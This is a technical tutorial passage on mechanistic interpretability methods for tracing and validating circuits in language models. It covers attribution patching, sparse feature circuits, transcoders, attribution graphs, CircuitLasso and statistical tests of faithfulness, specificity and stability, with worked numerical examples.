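An edge's effect is the product of three numbers. Suppose an earlier feature is stronger by 2 on the original prompt, each unit of it adds 0.5 to a later feature, and each unit of the later feature adds 0.4 to the score. The edge then contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Arora and colleagues traced neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B with a similar procedure, but without dictionaries or error terms.

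### Estimating the effect of a feature

Patching tens of thousands of active features would take too long, so analysts estimate each feature's effect as in edge attribution patching, by multiplying the difference in its activation by the gradient of the score.

Suppose a feature for plural subjects has an activation of 3.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the gradient is 0.4. The feature's estimated contribution to the logit difference is then (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 1.0. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once.

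The estimate assumes that the gradient stays at 0.4 all the way down to an activation of 0.5. If the gradient rises steadily to 0.8, its average is 0.6 and the true effect is 1.5. Integrated gradients, which EAP-IG also uses, correct for this by averaging the gradient between the two activations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues average it over ten points, starting at the counterfactual value and stopping one step before the original. In this example, that gives an estimated effect of 1.55.

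This accuracy takes a lot of computation because the analyst has to work through the sites one at a time. With SAEs at three sites in each of 26 blocks, ten points per site means 780 gradient calculations. EAP-IG needs only ten because it moves the whole input at once. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most features and error terms, but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much better.

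Jafari and colleagues introduced another correction, relevance patching (RelP), in 2025. It replaces each nonlinear step with a fixed linear one, based on what the step did on the original prompt. If a function turned an input of 2 into 1, RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.5, and it treats attention weights and rescaling factors as constants. In the earlier example, where the score is A + B capped at 1 and each head supplies 1, the ordinary gradients are zero, but RelP credits each head with 0.5, as EAP-IG does. The fixed factor can still mislead, because removing A alone would leave the score at 1.

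RelP needs no average over points, so one backward pass should be enough. However, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes RelP's running time as the same as EAP-IG's.

### Sparse feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the procedure on Pythia-70M with SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. The SAE error terms accounted for 1–15% of the variance, and leaving them out of the graph would have hidden part of the computation, so the researchers gave each site one error node per token position. Each error node receives a score like any feature but has no description.

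Across the four agreement patterns, fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. "Neurons" here includes coordinates of the residual stream and attention outputs as well as MLP neurons. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the behaviour, whereas getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds.

The node counts make the features look better than they are, because a feature node holds one number and an error node holds a whole vector. Marks and colleagues therefore also removed the error nodes. Performance dropped severely when they removed those for the residual stream, and less when they removed only those for the attention and MLP layers. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because earlier features tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different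 words from the ones used to find the circuit.

Raising the threshold produced a circuit small enough for a person to read, with 86 nodes, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs directly. Others detect the end of the clause "that the managers like" and carry the subject's number to that point. This explanation is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour. The circuit overlaps heavily with the one for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", which suggests that the model handles both kinds of interruption similarly.

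The method can also start without a chosen task. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped pieces of text on which the model seemed to behave similarly, then traced thousands of circuits using a zero baseline. In one group, the model continued sequences such as "A3 … A" with 4. This apparently single behaviour had several mechanisms, since some features copied the 3 from the earlier match and others turned a number into its successor. Without a fixed template, however, the researchers added up each feature's effects across token positions, so opposite effects could cancel.

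### Removing features from a classifier

A feature circuit is more useful if a person can read it and decide which parts a model should stop using. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it was impossible to tell from the labels whether the classifier had learned profession or gender.

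They traced a circuit for the classifier's accuracy and found 67 features. After looking at each feature's strongest examples and its effect on the output, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. SHIFT did not use balanced data before this test, but some of the comparison methods did.

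| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy should be close to 50%, which would mean the predictions carry no information about gender. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them using balanced data. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

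Although the labels made this task hard, judging the features was fairly easy, since most people know that gender doesn't determine profession. A subtler false cue would be harder to recognise from a feature's examples. Removing features was also much less effective when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. SHIFT alone reached 72.8% profession accuracy and 43.7% for the worst group, and retraining raised these to 94.2% and 92.4%. A probe on the SAE features, which requires no circuit, reached 90.5% and 87.5%, so the circuit's advantage there was modest.

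### Following a path through an MLP

SAE circuits have a weakness at every MLP. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the input of a neuron that outputs positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The effect depends on what the rest of the prompt contributes to the neuron's input:

| Input without the feature | Input with the feature | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
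| −5 | −3 | 0 |

With thousands of such neurons in the path, the strength of a connection can change from prompt to prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Patching can establish this for one prompt, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many prompts hides how the connection differs between them.

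Transcoders avoid this problem because the dot products that connect their features are fixed. An analyst can therefore rank all earlier features by their dot products with a later feature before running a prompt, then use the activations to see which ones matter on that prompt. To trace a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, keep its strongest contributors, repeat the calculation for each and merge the resulting paths. For paths through attention heads, they use OV attribution and take the attention pattern as given.

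The fixed weights can also help name a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's input direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which shows how strongly each token would activate the feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The researchers describe it as a feature for mainly Polish surnames. That label may be too narrow, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one.

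Transcoder features don't seem harder to understand than SAE features. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. The difference is too small to show that transcoders are better. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features appeared to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features.

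### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use cross-layer transcoders to shorten the chains of similar features that per-layer transcoders produce. They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
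| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on 50% of the test prompts. That may understate how often they agree on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

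The replacement model gives a different answer from the original model about half the time, which is too often to stand in for it, so researchers build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back in and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly, but this is no evidence that the features explain the answer, because the errors supply whatever the features miss.

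An attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the possible next tokens. Because everything between the features is now linear, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. An edge combines all direct routes between two features, including those through attention heads.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

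In the best-known example, from a companion paper, the Anthropic team applied the method to Haiku. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin". A direct edge also runs from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features, so part of the answer may come from an association between the two cities.

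The researchers tested whether Haiku uses the state by swapping Texas for California. They turned off the Texas features and turned on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the original answer came only from an association between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should have had no effect. This is good evidence that the model works out the state and uses it, although the swap changes whole groups of features and doesn't confirm every edge.

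To find the important part of a graph, Ameisen and colleagues convert all edges to absolute values and scale the inputs of each node to sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its edges. The figures below are invented for the Dallas prompt and assume that the "say Austin" features provide the whole input to the answer:

| Node | Inputs |
|---|---|
| "Say Austin" | "Texas" 0.5, "say a capital" 0.3, error 0.2 |
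| "Texas" | "Dallas" 0.8, error 0.2 |
| "Say a capital" | "capital" 1.0 |

The token "Dallas" has an influence of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and "capital" has 0.3. The errors have 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The features therefore trace 70% of the influence back to words in the prompt, a share that Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score. If A is the table of scaled edges and I is the identity matrix, all paths together are

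A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning removes the nodes with the least influence. Ameisen and colleagues show its effect on one graph for an acronym. The last column gives the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining graph explains, which they call completeness. The best score is 1, unlike for the ablation measure of the same name.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Inputs explained |
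|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The Dallas graph is one of the method's successes. The companion paper reports that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried, so an analyst who starts with a particular question may find that the graph doesn't answer it.

### Connections that hold across prompts

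A graph for one prompt doesn't show how the same features interact on other prompts. The fixed weights between transcoder features are an unreliable guide to these interactions because many are interference, meaning that they connect features that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights into a "say a game name" feature, many of the source features had no clear link to games.

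They filter the list by multiplying each weight by the source feature's average activation, where tokens count more if the target is strongly active. Suppose two source features both have a weight of 0.5. If the first always has an activation of 2 when the target is active, and the second is always inactive then, their filtered weights are 1.0 and 0. The filter made the list for the game feature much clearer, but it also removes real inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably turns the target off is never active at the same time as it.

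Arithmetic is easier, because the analyst can try every input. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections then made sense. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit. The second path uses "lookup" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That feature activates features for sums ending in 5.

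The lookup features exist because a single step can't recognise a sum. Suppose a feature's input is the sum of two contributions, one from each number. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active on both of the first two sums, it must be active on at least one of the others, so it can't respond only to a sum of 5.

The results of interventions were mostly consistent with this account. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92 by the same reasoning, but it gave 91.

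### The circuit-tracer tool

Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed an open-source library for making these graphs, according to Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing*. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method, as they report on Neuronpedia. The library, circuit-tracer, calculates a graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user change features to test it. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists transcoders for these models:

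| Model | Transcoders |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Per-layer, and cross-layer with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Cross-layer |

Gemma-2 2B runs on a free Colab GPU with 15 GB of memory, and users can also make graphs on Neuronpedia without installing anything. Gemma 3 requires a slower, experimental backend. The package on PyPI comes from a third party's copy of the code, so users who need the original have to install it from the developers' repository.

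By default, the tool traces back from just enough of the most likely next tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, and includes at most 7,500 feature nodes before pruning. At an L0 of 100, a 20-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B activates several times that many features, so the graph can leave out most of them.

In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced support for per-layer TopK transcoders. Selecting a Lorsa attention unit in Neuronpedia's graphs now shows which query and key features direct its attention.

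### Replacing gradients with regression

Gradient methods need at least one backward pass for each prompt, and a graph of every possible edge between features soon becomes very large. In June 2026, Yin and colleagues proposed CircuitLasso, which needs no backward passes or counterfactual prompts. It records the features on many sentences, then predicts each later feature from a weighted sum of earlier ones. It chooses the weights A to minimise

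‖Z_later − AᵀZ_earlier‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where Z holds the activations across all sentences. The second term penalises the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. The weights that remain become edges, always pointing from earlier to later layers.

Yin and colleagues first tested the method on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They counted how many edges each method got wrong:

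| Method | Average edge errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. Most of its errors (81%) were missing edges. But the test used the model's own components as nodes, so it didn't measure how accurately the method finds edges between SAE features.

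They then used it on features in place of the gradient step in SHIFT:

| Model | Time, SHIFT | Time, CircuitLasso | Accuracy after retraining, SHIFT | Accuracy after retraining, CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 258 s | 37 s | 93.1% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 371 s | 47 s | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 908 s | 107 s | 96.0% | 96.9% |

In this experiment, CircuitLasso only ranked features in a single layer by how well they predicted the profession, so the experiment didn't test a multi-layer circuit. The times also exclude the human judgements. If each feature takes a minute to read, the 59 features selected in the 9B model would take about an hour, compared with the 13 minutes saved on computing.

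Regression finds features that occur together, whether or not one affects the other. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues found an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They call it spurious and suspect that the two often appeared in the same training sentences. The method is therefore better for suggesting edges than for confirming them, and Yin and colleagues warn against treating its weights as exact causal effects.

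### Where the graphs fail

Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't explain why a head reads one token rather than another. This is its most serious omission when that selection is the main step. A graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended there. A less obvious case is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention. Their interventions also keep the attention patterns fixed, so a successful intervention can't rule out a missing attention mechanism.

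Error nodes can be just as damaging, because they have no inputs, so the trace stops when it reaches one. In one example, a user asks Haiku for malware in a message with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data. This is a considerable limitation, because unusual prompts are often the ones an analyst most wants to understand.

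Graphs of active features also leave out features that matter because they are inactive. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and a familiar name suppresses them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not show these features by default, but comparing it with a graph for an invented name, such as "Michael Batkin", reveals them. This is another reason to use a counterfactual prompt even when the method doesn't require one.

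Grouping features by hand introduces a different problem, because the analyst decides which differences between them to ignore. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, and Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because only the initial "D" mattered. That seems reasonable, but they chose groups according to the claim they wanted to illustrate. They found no automatic method that could replace this judgement. They also put a feature in a Michael Jordan group even though it responded more strongly to the word "synergy".

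Some grouping of features is hard to avoid. On twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active every time, so a "say during" group has to combine different features on different prompts. But a group can look like one step of an algorithm when its features do different things. Before naming a group, the analyst should check that its features affect the same later nodes in the same direction. It would also help to have a second person group the features without knowing the proposed explanation.

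Finally, the replacement model may reach the right answer by a different mechanism from the original. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with per-layer transcoders shows a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph reduces the path to features in the first layer and hides this interaction. If the interaction occurs in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents how that model works, even if both models predict "Denmark".

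Ameisen and colleagues tested this more generally by making the same change to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew much larger over further layers. Larger dictionaries didn't remove these differences and sometimes increased them. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. That is good enough to choose which connections to test first. A long chain also needs checks at its intermediate steps, because getting the expected answer after changing the first feature doesn't show that the model went through them.

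## Testing the circuit before reporting it

A list of heads or a graph of features is a hypothesis about how the model produces a behaviour. The search picked those parts because they scored well on particular prompts, so the circuit needs testing on evidence the search didn't use. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, since there is little point in steering the features of a circuit that fails on new prompts.

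### Faithfulness and completeness on held-out prompts

The analyst sets some prompts aside before the search and measures faithfulness and completeness on them. Li and Subramani found circuits on 1,000 examples per task and tested them on 200 others. If faithfulness is 0.85 on the search prompts but 0.55 on the held-out ones, the search has probably selected units that matter only for particular names or nouns. Low faithfulness on both sets means the circuit lacks something the model uses. High faithfulness with poor completeness suggests that another part of the model can perform the same function.

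Averages can hide large errors. If the circuit scores 0.1 higher than the model on 90% of prompts and 0.9 lower on the other 10%, the average difference is zero. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts how often the circuit outscores the model, which should be about half the time. The test allowed 40% to 60%. Of six published circuits, only the two from transformers built from known programs passed. The four from trained transformers, including the indirect object circuit, failed.

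### Random circuits of the same size

A circuit that keeps much of the model may be faithful whichever parts it contains. To check for this, Shi and colleagues compare the circuit with 100 random ones, each made by joining random paths from the input to the output. A circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 to establish, at the 5% significance level, that it is more faithful than 90% of random circuits. If it fails, its score reflects its size more than the choice of parts. The indirect object circuit beat even random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

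The random circuits should also contain the same kinds of unit as the circuit being tested. A random draw of 20 units from Gemma-2-2B's heads and MLPs includes about two MLPs on average, so it is a poor control for a circuit of 20 MLPs.

The same comparison can be used for damage, by testing whether ablating the circuit hurts performance more than ablating a random one. However, Shi and colleagues found that replacing the entire model's values with those from a counterfactual prompt did less damage on the indirect object task than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

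### Removing each part in turn

Next, the analyst removes one connection at a time from the circuit and measures how much the score changes. Removing even an irrelevant connection is likely to change the score, so Shi and colleagues estimate the size of that change. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's connections and record the change, repeating this thousands of times. If removing one of the circuit's original connections changes the score no more than this, that connection is probably unnecessary.

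Testing many connections produces some false alarms, so the significance level is divided by the number of tests. For 100 connections, a 5% level becomes 0.05% for each test.

Removing about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, or about half of those in the circuit for choosing a later year, didn't reduce faithfulness much. Failing this test is less serious than failing the earlier ones, because the circuit may still contain the right mechanism along with some parts it doesn't need. Before deleting two apparently useless parts, the analyst should test the circuit with both removed, in case each is a backup for the other.

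### Steering a feature up and down

If a feature has the role the analyst gives it, changing its activation should change the answer by a predictable amount. Suppose a plural-subject feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the agreement score. Setting the activation to 0 should lower the score by 1.2, and setting it to 8 should raise it by 1.2. The analyst writes down both predictions before running the model.

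| Change at 0 | Change at 8 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | +1.0 | The prediction is about right |
| −0.1 | 0.0 | The feature has little effect, or other parts compensate |
| −1.1 | +0.2 | The feature matters, but its effect saturates |
| −1.1 | −0.9 | An activation of 8 is abnormal and damages the model |

The prediction should also cover what stays the same. Steering a feature for grammatical number shouldn't change the choice between "are" and "were". Steering by the same amount in a random direction shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have.

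Writing predictions down first matters because a flexible explanation can seem to fit almost any result afterwards. In the arithmetic example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a researcher could easily gloss over an answer of 91 when the predicted answer was 92. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a study of circuit discovery, Mahale (2026) fixed the analysis plan in advance and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome.

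A circuit with high faithfulness still needs this test. Seth and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking a model's units for pruning, and the rankings with better patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). This result comes from one model and one task, but it is a good reason to measure an intervention's effect directly. Their software can also steer the model by adding a vector to the output of selected heads. Steering this way is a blunter test than changing one feature, and their experiments don't cover it.

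### Prompts outside the template

The last basic test runs the circuit on new prompts. Seth and colleagues suggest paraphrases, irrelevant extra sentences and a related task, such as finding the indirect object in a two-sentence context. They divide the circuit's score on the new prompts by its score on the old ones, so a drop in faithfulness from 0.8 to 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.5.

If the ratio is low, the circuit may be incomplete, or the model may use a different mechanism for the new wording. Repeating the search on the new prompts helps to distinguish these cases. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates activate distinct circuits, so it searches each template separately. In either case, the claim should cover only the wording on which the circuit works.

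A circuit that passes on paraphrases still needs the earlier tests. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It recovered 85% of the behaviour when they patched the rest of the model, and paraphrasing left its score unchanged. But when they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the model leaned towards complying.

### Do a head's features add up to the head?

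These tests examine the circuit at one level of detail. An analyst who explains a head in terms of its features should also check that the two levels agree.

A head's direct effect on the logit difference is a sum if the rescaling factors stay fixed. With an SAE trained on the heads' separate outputs, every active feature has a segment for the head, and so does the error term. The SAE's bias cancels when the analyst measures the change between a prompt and its counterfactual. Suppose the head contributes 1.2 logits, its features contribute 0.7 and the error contributes 0.5. The features then explain

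0.7 / 1.2 = 58%

of the head's direct effect, and 42% has no label. If the parts don't add up to 1.2, there is a mistake in the calculation. One possible mistake is using features from a residual stream SAE, which also include what other units wrote.

It would be misleading to rescale the 0.7 to 100% and describe the features as the whole head. It is better to separate the features that the explanation names from the rest:

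| Part of the head's effect | Logits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named features | 0.6 | 50% |
| All other features | 0.1 | 8% |
| Error term | 0.5 | 42% |

The analyst can then remove the error term alone. If the score falls by about 0.5, the model uses something the dictionary missed, and a wider dictionary or one with a higher L0 may recover part of it. If the score barely changes, later units may be compensating for the removal.

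The report should total the positive and negative feature contributions separately, because a net contribution of 0.7 can come from features that add 2.0 and others that subtract 1.3. The error term can also cancel part of what the features contribute. If the features contribute 1.5 and the error contributes −0.3, the net effect is 1.2 and the features explain 125% of it, so a percentage this high reflects cancellation and shouldn't be counted as success.

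The SAE's unexplained variance can't replace this calculation because it measures only the size of the error. The error's effect also depends on how much of it lies along the direction that separates "are" from "is", so a small error can matter a lot and a large one can be harmless. In Li and Subramani's experiments with Gemma Scope, the unexplained variance ranged from 6% to 53% depending on the layer.

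The sum also holds only for direct effects. The effects of ablating features one at a time may total 0.4, while ablating them together has an effect of 0.7, because some of them can replace each other.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass all these tests and still not be particular to its task. Li and Subramani's study from May 2026 therefore adds two measures. Consistency is the share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the task's shared circuit, averaged over examples. If an example has 23 important units and 20 of them are in the shared circuit, the share is 87%. Specificity compares damage:

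specificity gap = accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost from ablating other tasks' circuits

If ablating the agreement circuit lowers agreement accuracy by 60 points, and ablating the circuits for other tasks lowers it by 52 points on average, the difference is 8 points.

They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a science exam benchmark. They found the circuits with both EAP-IG and RelP.

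As the first section described, circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits were less consistent but more specific. For heads and MLPs, RelP gave a gap of only 5.4 points, almost all of it from the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points. For neurons, RelP gave a gap of 26.8 points, close to the EAP-IG figure. Mean ablation gave similar results.

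Specificity is low because the circuits share MLPs, and this overlap can be extreme. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuit for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLPs and nothing else. Zeroing nearly every MLP is bound to harm any task. The circuit also leaves too few MLPs for a random control of the same kind, so the evidence that this particular circuit is necessary deserves some caution. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLPs and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

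For most tasks, ablating only the units exclusive to that task's circuit still damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive units removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Li and Subramani then repeated the experiments on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope's residual stream SAEs, which have 16,384 features per layer. They kept the error terms fixed. These are the averages for EAP-IG:

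| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 91–100% (range) | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Units in the shared circuit | About 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

Features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the difference in consistency comes from addition, where features reached 41% and neurons 4%. Without addition, features averaged 12.6% and neurons 10.5%. Dictionaries with 65,000 features per layer gave no improvement on the three tasks where they were tried.

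A circuit made of features shared across examples can miss features that affect the answer. In the indirect object task, ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the template, while the features that determine the name differ between examples.

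An analyst who has a circuit for only one task can't claim that it is specific to that task without testing at least one unrelated task, and preferably a related one too. Until then, the safer claim is that the model needs these units for the task. A low gap may mean that the model uses general-purpose parts for many tasks, rather than that the search failed. The results are limited to small models and tasks that need only short answers. The researchers also added up each unit's scores across token positions, so they didn't test circuits that specify positions, which might separate tasks better.

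### Stability across samples, methods and settings

CircuitKIT, a library Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, includes many of these checks. It has 13 discovery methods and can repeat a search on different samples of prompts. It measures stability with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

Using EAP-IG on six models and two tasks, Seth and colleagues found an average Jaccard index between 0.80 and 0.92 across three random seeds. The overlap is high partly because a circuit keeps 70% of the heads and MLPs at the setting used, and two random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.54. The large size also narrows the gap between a circuit's score and that of a random selection. On the indirect object task in Gemma-2-2B, the circuit had a perfect patching score, but this was only 1.2 times the score of a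 random selection of the same size.

They also compared six methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The patching score uses counterfactual values for everything outside the circuit, and the ablation score uses zeros. The last column shows how many of 15 heads from the published circuit were among each method's top 15 units.

| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Published heads found |
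|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a different path between the two inputs. IBCircuit trains a mask, and CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts. ACDC is poorly suited to a fixed circuit size, which partly explains its result. CD-T's result could be compatible with the published circuit, though it appears to show a completely different mechanism. Of CD-T's top 15 units, 12 are MLPs, while the published circuit lists only heads and leaves every MLP intact.

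Li and Subramani's comparison of methods is more worrying, because the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. At the level of heads and MLPs, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

Mahale varied seven choices at once on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, including the discovery method, the ablation and the score. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. Two of these circuits typically shared 4% of their combined connections. Much of this difference comes from size, since the circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 inside one of 10,000 shares only 0.1%. But among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed on whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or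 late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contained some information about where the behaviour was, but not enough to settle even this broad question.

Changing the sample of prompts had almost no effect on Mahale's disagreement rate, so agreement across seeds is weak evidence of agreement across methods. Other studies find that the sample matters more. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that even the exact effect of each connection varied widely between indirect object prompts. The paper recommends repeating the whole search on resampled data, and used 100 resamples. The analyst can then report how often each unit appears, since a head found in 97 of 100 circuits deserves more confidence than one found in 55.

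### A worked reporting template

A report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, including those the circuit failed. Mahale proposes listing every defensible setting and reporting the share under which the claim holds. There are often too many combinations to test them all, but a dozen is manageable. The example below uses invented figures for subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B.

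| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Choosing "are" or "is" to match the subject; average logit difference 4.0 |
| Prompts | 1,000 pairs for the search and 200 held-out pairs, like "The parents" and "The parents of the boy"; 100 pairs with a relative clause as a new template |
| Ablation | Counterfactual values outside the circuit, separately at each position; repeated with mean values |
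| Units at each level | 5 blocks; 9 heads and 4 MLPs; 21 pairs of a unit and a position; 46 features |
| Share explained | Heads and MLPs: faithfulness 0.82, completeness 0.21. Features without error terms: faithfulness 0.55. Main head: features supply 0.7 of 1.2 logits (58%) |
| Share in error terms | Main head: 0.5 of 1.2 logits (42%). Whole circuit: restoring the error terms raises faithfulness from 0.55 to 0.80 |
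| Random controls | More faithful than all 100 random circuits with the same number of heads and MLPs |
| Steering | 8 of 10 features changed the score as predicted in both directions |
| Stability | Average Jaccard index of 0.71 across 100 resamples (chance 0.03) and 0.35 between EAP-IG and RelP |
| Settings | The main claim holds in 10 of 12 combinations of ablation, score and method |
| Tests failed | Faithfulness falls to 0.45 on relative clauses; the specificity gap is only 7 points; 2 features had no effect when steered |
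| Claim | On the two simple templates, these heads and MLPs carry the subject's number to the verb. The features explain part of how they do it. The circuit is not specific to agreement |

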